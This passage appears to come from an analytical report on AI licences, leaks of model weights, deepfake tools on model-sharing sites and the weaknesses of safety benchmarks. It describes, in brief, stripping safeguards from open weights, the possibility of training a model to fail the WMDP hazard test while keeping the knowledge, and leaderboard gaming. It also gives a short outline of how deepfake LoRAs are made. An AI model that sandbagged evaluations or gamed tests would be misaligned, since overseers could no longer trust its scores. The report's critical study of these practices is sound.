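The researchers then checked whether work built on the few complete datasets and models kept the owner's name. The dataset's copyright notice appeared in 16 of 58 models trained on such datasets (27.59%), and the model's notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 applications (5.75%). The first sample is small, and the search matched exact wording, so it would have missed rephrased notices.

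The researchers warn that a missing licence text may put reuse outside the licence and expose users to lawsuits. That seems unlikely in most cases, since a publisher who chose an MIT label would struggle to persuade a court that they had not meant to give permission. The finding is more worrying for restrictive licences, because a developer who doesn't make the small effort of copying a page of text is unlikely to pass on a condition that would lose them customers.

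### What happens to non-commercial restrictions

The licence for wukong100m, a dataset of images with Chinese captions, forbids commercial use and derivatives. Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on it, none of which kept any such restriction. If a trained model counts as a derivative, the dataset's terms forbid publishing those models under any licence.

The 2026 survival figures combine non-commercial licences with no-derivatives ones, but Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 audit reports them separately. It found that non-commercial terms survived from dataset to model in 20.7% of cases and from model to application in 6.7%.

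This is also the hardest kind of conflict to repair. A company selling a product built on non-commercial data has to get the dataset owner's consent, switch to another model, or argue that the restriction never applied to the model. Correcting the model's licence label, which is often enough when a model trained on share-alike data has been mislabelled, doesn't help here because a new label can't supply the permission the owner withheld.

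### Licences that forbid particular uses

Some developers allow commercial use but forbid specific harmful uses. The best-known licences that do this are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which typically ban deception, malware and illegal activity, and sometimes surveillance or medical decisions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face have licences with such clauses. The team also runs a website that generates custom RAIL licences, and the most popular version limits the work to research.

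These restrictions usually disappear at the last step, when a model is used in an application. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a use-restricting RAIL licence. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used it and had a known licence of their own, and 314 of those licences were not use-restricting. Across all models with such licences, 4.2% of the links to applications kept a use-restricting licence. Neglect is a more likely cause than defiance, since developers also overlook warnings that protect themselves. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found no sign of provenance checks in the common ways that programmers load models publicly flagged as security risks.

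Even when a RAIL licence is passed on intact, compliance is hard to check. A scanner can detect that an application loads StarCoder, but usually not how customers use the application. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, concede that tools for checking adherence are "severely lacking".

Ai2 tried to deal with this through its ImpACT licence. According to Atkinson, users had to report the risks of what they were building and roughly estimate its environmental impact, and Ai2 could publish the names of people who misused its work. This was sensible for a nonprofit, because publishing a name costs far less than a lawsuit, and Ai2 would have learned from the reports who was using its work and why. Ai2 has since released datasets under ODC-BY, which requires little more than attribution. Atkinson regrets the general move to permissive licences and doubts that a ban on military or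 commercial use would deter many researchers.

Other developers put their restrictions in a separate policy and release the model under an ordinary open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, and only 21.2% had a use policy mentioned in their documentation. Where a model has both a permissive licence and a use policy, the licence will often take precedence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing the work on, which don't include obeying a policy on the developer's website. The same applies to a "for research only" notice above an Apache label on a model card.

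### Can anyone license a model's weights?

All these licences assume that the publisher owns something to license. For a model's weights, or parameters, that is doubtful.

Suppose a university offers a model for non-commercial use and makes each visitor accept the terms before downloading. A student accepts them, then uploads a copy elsewhere, labelled as Apache-licensed. A startup downloads that copy and sells a product based on it. If the university holds copyright in the weights, it can sue the startup for infringement, even though the startup never accepted the terms. Without copyright, the university's main claim is against the student, for breach of contract.

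*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains why the university would probably have trouble proving copyright in the model's weights in the United States. American copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, such as a procedure or a method of operation, and weights look much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

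The best argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human reads. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Their argument seems stronger, but courts have not settled the question.

A publisher could look for copyright elsewhere. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software. A developer could also claim that the weights contain copies of training material that it owns. Few will want to, because authors who sue AI companies make the same claim about their own books.

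*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains copies of the works it learned from, everyone who copies the weights copies those works too. If this is right, a novelist might have a claim against the startup even when the university that trained the model has no claim of its own.

Contract law may not fully protect the university even against the student. Some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that merely recreates a right to control copying, reasoning that federal copyright law already governs the matter, while others routinely enforce such contracts. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms, despite many open violations.

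### What a non-commercial label achieves

The label does influence people who read it and could suffer for ignoring it. The practitioners whom Mahari and colleagues consulted weigh a dataset's licence along with its source, its creator and whether other developers already use it. A large company with a legal department may well avoid a non-commercial dataset, or ask the owner for a commercial licence. A company that saw the label would also find it harder to claim later that it thought it had permission.

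Research-only labels mainly deter cautious companies, which need them least, while careless startups and anonymous users use the data anyway. Mahari and colleagues found that non-commercial datasets were more varied than commercially usable ones, with more creative tasks and more material in less common languages. Developers who obey the labels therefore end up with narrower data than those who ignore them.

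A non-commercial licence mostly gives a dataset owner the right to complain about a breach, but the owner has to discover it first. Many never will, because so few developers list their training data. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to add a contract or gated access.

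## How models released for research escape their terms

Even with a contract or gated access, a publisher has much less control over a model that people download than over one it runs itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask for, refuse some requests, suspend accounts and replace the model when it finds a fault. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 this way, an image generator it opened to registered users in 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that its precautions included filtered training data, blocked prompts, checks on finished images and continual updates. Researchers still got some sexual images past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate pictures of particular people on a large scale.

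Publishers of downloadable weights cannot see how people use the model, refuse particular uses or take the file back, because people can run it on computers that never connect to the publisher. Researchers have generally found that anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards. The licence is the only control left. The publishers of Stable Diffusion reserve the right in their licence to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but they have no technical means of making anyone comply. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms on models with downloadable weights "effectively unenforceable".

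### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it offered the weights under a non-commercial licence, case by case, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link through which people download a file from one another's computers. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release method. It also sent takedown requests, including one to GitHub that alleged copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use". The broader wording was prudent because copyright may not cover model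 weights. Without copyright, Meta could mainly pursue whichever approved researcher had broken the agreement. A developer can identify a leaker by hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy, but this does not recover the model.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own computers instead. The charge is persuasive, because Meta had given people it could not supervise a file that anyone could copy. The senators had less evidence of harm. Their examples of actual use were automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers, and they mostly warned of fraud and other crimes that might follow.

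Meta loosened the terms for its next model, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

### Stable Diffusion's three publishers

Stable Diffusion's own developers dropped the research-only terms after about two weeks. CompVis (the Munich university group), Runway and Stability AI each published a version.

| Version | Publisher | Date | Terms |
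|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3, for approved researchers | CompVis | August 2022 | Research only, no redistribution |
| 1.1 to 1.4, for everyone | CompVis | 22 August 2022 | Commercial use allowed, some uses forbidden |
| 1.5 | Runway | October 2022 | The same licence |
| 2.0 | Stability AI | November 2022 | A similar licence |

The researchers' licence for Stable Diffusion's weights was a few lines long and forbade recipients to pass them on. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced it with a RAIL licence that allowed commercial use. The same update to the project's page still called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against using them in products without further safety measures. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* kept the phrase "intended for research purposes only" next to the new licence. A company could therefore sell a service built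 on the weights without breaking any binding term, while CompVis could say it had recommended against doing so.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* had already promised a public release "soon", so the research stage was more of a trial period than a lasting restriction. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* then told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". The licence makes users accountable for the images they generate and excludes contributors' liability to them for damages. This exclusion protects the publishers only against people who accept the licence. It does not stop a woman who finds her face in a fake nude image from suing, because she has not accepted the licence, but she would need to find a law that makes the publisher liable to her.

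Runway's release of version 1.5 led to a public quarrel. In the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c reported that Stability AI had asked the site to remove the model as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, credited the model to Esser and Rombach, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request. Users there pointed out that version 1.5 was built on earlier versions whose licence let anyone distribute modified copies. On that reading, no partner could veto a release by another, so the least cautious of the three could decide when a model became public. Who had published which version mattered again when Getty Images sued Stability AI in London.

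Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 barely three months after the first public release, according to Meyer (2022) in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. The company had filtered explicit pictures out of the new version's training data, but users who disliked the change kept using 1.5. Stanford researchers had called 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, describing the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models". This had little effect, since Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an exact copy of the deleted file and Hugging Face has listed another copy with 2.36 million downloads.

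### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

A restriction can also fail without anyone copying the restricted file. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including drugs. The companies described it in *Nature* in May 2024 and offered a free website for non-commercial predictions, but did not release the code. After scientists complained that they could not check the work, Google DeepMind published the code in November 2024 under a non-commercial licence. It gave the weights only to applicants from universities and other non-commercial organisations, and forbade them to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

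Other groups were already rebuilding AlphaFold 3 when its weights were released in November 2024. The *Nature* paper explained the method in detail, and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, supplied most of the necessary data. The startup Chai Discovery had released its own model, Chai-1, in September. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 within days of AlphaFold 3's weights, and put the code and weights under an MIT licence so that drug companies could use them freely. ByteDance and the OpenFold Consortium, a group of academic and industry laboratories, have also published versions that allow commercial use.

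None of these teams had to break Google DeepMind's terms, because copyright does not protect a scientific method and each team trained its own weights. This is a good outcome for drug research because laboratories got a tool they could inspect and companies got an alternative to a single supplier. The same ease of reproduction would be less welcome for a biological model with hazardous uses. Responsibility is also clearer than after a leak. A named group at MIT chose to release Boltz-1, so nobody has reason to blame Google DeepMind if the model makes a bad prediction.

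### Alpaca and Vicuna

Developers can also transfer some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses for less than $500. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the examples for less than $100 and called the result Alpaca.

Alpaca came with three sets of restrictions. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models from its outputs, and Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the Stanford team was holding back the weights while it discussed them with Meta. The team also soon took its public demonstration offline. But it had published the training examples and the method, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could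 make a close equivalent within hours on a good home graphics card.

Later that month, researchers at Berkeley and several other universities released Vicuna. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which are useless without LLaMA. This safeguard was ineffective because LLaMA was already available as a torrent.

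OpenAI's terms gave it little protection against this sort of copying. They bound its customers, but Vicuna's makers had collected conversations that other people had posted on a public website. OpenAI also could not easily claim copyright in the conversations, because its terms gave users whatever rights it had in the answers. The copying was only partial, though, since models trained this way tended to pick up ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge.

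### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

These cases date from a period when developers still tried to limit powerful open language models to research. Most leading open models now allow commercial use from the start. Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights, generally under permissive terms. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under an MIT licence and expressly allowed others to train models on its outputs. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 that April, and OpenAI used the same licence in August for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Some licences set conditions for very large businesses, such as Moonshot AI's requirement that the biggest commercial users of Kimi K2 display the model's name.

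These models carry no research restriction, so a startup that deploys one in a clinic breaks no promise to the publisher, and the publisher can't cite a research-only label when something goes wrong. Releasing a model this way is more honest than allowing commercial use while calling the weights research artifacts. But an injured patient is left in much the same position, because permissive licences also disclaim liability.

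Non-commercial terms are still common for image generators. Rombach and Esser later co-founded Black Forest Labs, which released the Flux models in August 2024. One of the most popular, Flux.1-dev, has a non-commercial licence, and users accept its terms on Hugging Face before they download it.

### Deepfakes on demand

Deepfakes, realistic fake pictures of identifiable people, are the best-measured misuse of open image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the tools people download to make them. Most of these tools are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that let an existing model depict a new subject, such as one woman's face. According to online guides, making one takes about 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

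Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The tag covered many people who were not famous in the usual sense. More than 1,100 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers.

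The team then collected 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They used the variants' names and descriptions to identify the ones meant to depict a real person. These made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants, about 2,080 in all, and 96% of them depicted women. No model card that the team examined mentioned the person's consent.

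The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study measures the supply of tools, not the number of victims. One download might produce no images or thousands. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. During the study, Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, but the counts come from public data and another team found something similar. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined 221,304 files on Civitai and found 33,804 flagged as made to replicate real people.

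Evidence about victims is harder to connect to particular models. According to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues, a US clearing house received 4,700 reports of child exploitation involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The totals also include material such as grooming guides, and do not show which models the offenders used.

Video generators seem to be following the same course. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of its models for ten families of open video generators. Alibaba's Wan models, which have a permissive licence, accounted for 62% of the results for sexual content and 41% of the other results. The searches did not separate fake pictures of real people from other sexual content, so the figures reflect which tools people prefer and do not measure how much abuse they commit.

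### Who could have stopped it

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself that somebody made with a LoRA from Civitai. The maker is probably anonymous and worked on a home computer. A non-commercial licence on the underlying model does not stop someone from making such pictures for private amusement, and a ban on harmful uses helps only if the publisher finds out about them.

The uploaders were easier to reach. All of the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975, and Civitai could have suspended the most active ones. It almost certainly knew what the models were for, since uploaders usually named them after the women they depicted, and users tipped the creators in Civitai's own currency. But its rules on real people dealt with the pictures displayed on the site, so an uploader who advertised a LoRA with clothed examples did not strictly break them.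 Civitai was stricter about children and could evidently enforce those rules, since Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors.

The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux had one good opportunity to prevent misuse, which was before release, when they chose the training data and decided whether to publish the weights. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer who releases a capable video model without filtering its data or adding adequate safeguards "foreseeably" contributes to the harm. The argument applies equally to image models, at least those released since 2023, when the misuse of Stable Diffusion was common knowledge.

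Companies outside the AI supply chain eventually forced the change. Civitai lost its credit card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That same week, the site announced a ban on models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 such models. The threat to Civitai's income did more in a few weeks than the licences had in more than two years. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) sensibly includes payment processors in its map of the technologies behind these images.

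Some of the deleted files survived on other sites. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how Civitai users had copied them to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August, which it treats as possible displacement from Civitai. But 5,000 is at most a tenth of what Civitai removed, and users could not find the Hugging Face copies by searching for a celebrity's name.

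In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site restricts. Only 935 were for depicting real people, and most of the others were for sexual content in general or for copying protected characters and styles. About 12% of all the models were still available after their original host banned them. The 935 cannot be compared directly with the Oxford count, because Wang and colleagues searched for suggestive keywords and would have missed a file called "Test model". Still, the ban most likely made these tools considerably harder to find for someone acting on impulse but did little to stop anyone determined.

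### What gated access has and hasn't prevented

Researchers have good reasons to want a model's weights. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on it. Atkinson, who opposes special legal treatment for open models, accepts that they give researchers stable conditions, cheaper customisation and a way to study a model's internal calculations. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train anything like LLaMA, and that restricted access held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Blumenthal and Hawley conceded much of this in the Senate letter, but the experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* still saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI.

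Gated access also lets the developer decide who may examine its work. Meta considered applicants affiliated with institutions, and Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 excluded companies. A self-taught programmer, or a small group like the volunteers who started LAION, has a weaker application than a professor at a famous university, however good the research. A developer could also reject its critics, who would have no way to appeal.

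Access restrictions don't work reliably, which makes these drawbacks harder to accept. LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week, and *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that conscientious researchers would follow Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked copy. Stanford was still withholding Alpaca's weights when anyone on 4chan could get LLaMA, the model it was built on. AlphaFold 3's restrictions gave Google DeepMind only a short lead before companies had free alternatives.

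The risk of a leak grows with the number of people given access. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, a release to 50 people has about a 5% chance of at least one leak, and a release to 1,000 people has about a 63% chance. The true risk per person is unknown, but because the risk adds up across recipients, an access policy broad enough to be fair to outsiders is unlikely to keep a popular model secret.

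Keeping the weights on the developer's computers avoids this problem. The senators asked Meta about a "sandbox", in which approved researchers could have run LLaMA without taking a copy. A well-designed sandbox could allow many experiments on a model's internal workings while letting the developer watch for misuse. It would also let the developer watch the research and withdraw the model halfway through a study. Giving the developer that much control is probably not justified for an ordinary language model, but it is much easier to justify for a model that could help someone cause mass harm, because the developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copies.

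## How benchmarks spread responsibility for safety claims

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have to judge the model largely by its test scores. Universities and nonprofits write many of the tests. A hospital may choose software partly because the model inside it did well on a safety benchmark, even though the developer quoting the score didn't design the benchmark and the benchmark's designers have never seen the software.

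Responsibility for a safety claim can get lost in three ways. Developers cite test scores as assurance that a model is safe, which the test makers never promised. Developers also train on material from the test, so the score stops measuring what it used to. And the people who run tests depend on developers for money, access or data, which makes it harder for them to act as a check.

### Scores as assurance

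BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Asked whether the old man or the young one forgot an appointment, a model should reply that it can't tell. Choosing the old man suggests a stereotype. A companion set, BBQ Disambiguated, supplies the missing facts, so its questions test ordinary reading comprehension. The BBQ paper presented the companion set as a point of comparison, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind cited it as a safety metric.

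The paper's title is a term for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. To see which safety benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher result means a safer model.

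| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Answering correctly when the facts are given | 76.8% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
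| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability.

Those benchmarks are still useful. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is less likely to mislead a patient, whether the improvement came from safety research or from more computing power. But the developer can't treat the higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded, and the same larger model may flatter its users more. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations have probably changed.

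The BBQ case also resembles what happens to non-commercial labels. Ren and colleagues found "little to no reinforcement" of the norms that authors set for using their safety benchmarks, and many authors set none. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 explicitly state which risks they cover. Developers who use the other 138 are free to decide what a good score means.

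### What a refusal rate measures

Developers often support safety claims by citing the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The abstract of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reporting both numbers is good practice, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first but be useless. The report also includes tests by outside firms. However, the refusal rate applies only to the model as Reflection released it, not to copies whose safeguards users have removed.

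The rate also depends heavily on the scorer, meaning the model that judges the answers and the instructions it follows. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks, all built using the usage policies of major AI companies, and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

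A developer could truthfully publish very different safety figures for the same answers, depending on which benchmark's scorer it used. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's own prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer looks for specific harmful details and marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

Changing the scorer generally altered the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because they had so few models. The rankings were steadier at the extremes. One of Google's Gemma models was always among the three safest, and two models modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. Models fine-tuned for a particular field varied most in rank. A finance model ranged over nine places out of thirteen, and Meditron3, a medical model,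 over six. This is a problem for anyone building a medical app, because the models they most want to compare are the ones whose ranking depends most on the choice of test.

Even an agreed refusal rate would not show how much harm to expect. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that ask for such content

They apply it to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using real conversations to estimate how often people ask for each kind of content. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, but sexual requests were far more common, at 5.93% of real queries compared with 0.05% for self-harm. By the formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a much lower frequency for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic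 error.) The correction still ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of sexual stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm.

Benchmarks outside safety have these weaknesses too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and warned that claims are poorly supported when a task is only weakly linked to the quality it is supposed to measure. Benchmark authors should fix what they can. But the developer picks the benchmark and writes the claim, so the developer should be responsible for the claim even if every number in it is accurate.

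### Training on the test

If researchers post a benchmark's questions and answers on the web, Common Crawl may copy the page, and a developer may train a model on it without noticing. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested, so a public benchmark becomes less reliable the longer it stays online.

A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing its exact questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed this for Chatbot Arena, a popular website that began as an academic project. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. A company that runs its own model for the site receives the prompts that visitors send to that model, which are a good guide to what future visitors will ask.

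The team fine-tuned versions of a model on the same amount of data, changing only how much of it came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the Arena's style. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but it gained little on other tasks. The improvement was real for people who ask Arena-style questions, but leaderboard readers tend to take a high rank as a sign of general quality.

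The experiment shows what a company could gain by training this way, but it doesn't show that any company did. The opportunity to do so was unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the Arena's data, 68 times as much as leading academic and nonprofit laboratories. Visitors who wrote prompts helped judge the models and, perhaps without realising it, supplied material for improving them.

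### Evaluators who depend on developers

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2%. The FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until then. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and the post reported that they had not known of OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

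The terms of the funding were a bigger problem than the funding itself. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check this.

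Both organisations share the blame for the secrecy. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to make the partnership public, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the agreement didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them and promised to disclose sponsors from the outset in future. Models have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath, so suspicions that OpenAI's systems couldn't really do such mathematics now look mistaken. The complaint about disclosure is still valid, and it would be more serious for a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

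Chatbot Arena's organisers also depended on developers for visitors, since a leaderboard without the newest models would attract few. This gave them reason to keep the large companies happy. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model in private and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The team found none from academic laboratories.

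This practice raises scores even if the versions are equally good. Votes are noisy, so each score includes some random error, and the highest of several scores will usually overstate the model's quality. To test this, the team submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. These trials are more persuasive than the paper's simulation, for which it gives two inconsistent estimates of the gain.

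Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about unequal treatment. They disclose this and acknowledge that the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large companies. Visitors who relied on the ranking could not have known about those concessions.

Evaluators can depend on developers even when everyone acts in good faith. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was able to test a developer's models before release only because the developer gave it access. It also found that some released models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on certain biology tests. An evaluator who can't get a version without refusals has to guess whether such a model could have answered those questions correctly.

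### Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge

Benchmark authors face a harder choice when the questions themselves could help someone cause harm. Two groups with overlapping membership made opposite decisions.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that cost over $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers' private tests were narrow and kept other researchers from working on safeguards. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about knowledge that precedes, is close to or forms part of hazardous knowledge. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set under American export rules.

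According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together. They also wanted developers to use the benchmark for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Their own method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It barely changed the model's general knowledge, though it removed some harmless introductory virology.

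A low score looks safer here, which reverses the usual incentive to cheat. A developer could train a model to fail these 4,157 questions and leave most of the hazardous knowledge in place. Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on WMDP, judged it not prone to safetywashing. They are right that building a bigger model won't improve the result, but training on the questions might. Li and colleagues guarded against this by developing their method on scientific papers and other text instead of the questions. They then checked it on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy fell about as much on these as on the public ones, so the model had not just learned to fail the published test.

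The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much smaller and more practical. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also led the work on WMDP, built it with 57 expert virologists. Its 322 questions ask how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and many include images. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the questions require tacit knowledge that people can't easily find on the web. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while experts averaged 22.1%.

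The VCT's builders did not release it for general download. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic describing it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* still lists it among the three publicly described tests that developers use most often to assess biological risk.

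Publishing WMDP let outsiders check developers' claims and build on the work. Researchers still use it, as in the unlearning paper *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). That paper's version has only about 3,670 questions, so people comparing WMDP scores need to check which version each score refers to. Readers have to take the VCT's questions and reported score largely on trust, but crawlers are less likely to pick up the questions, and the builders know which organisations have them.

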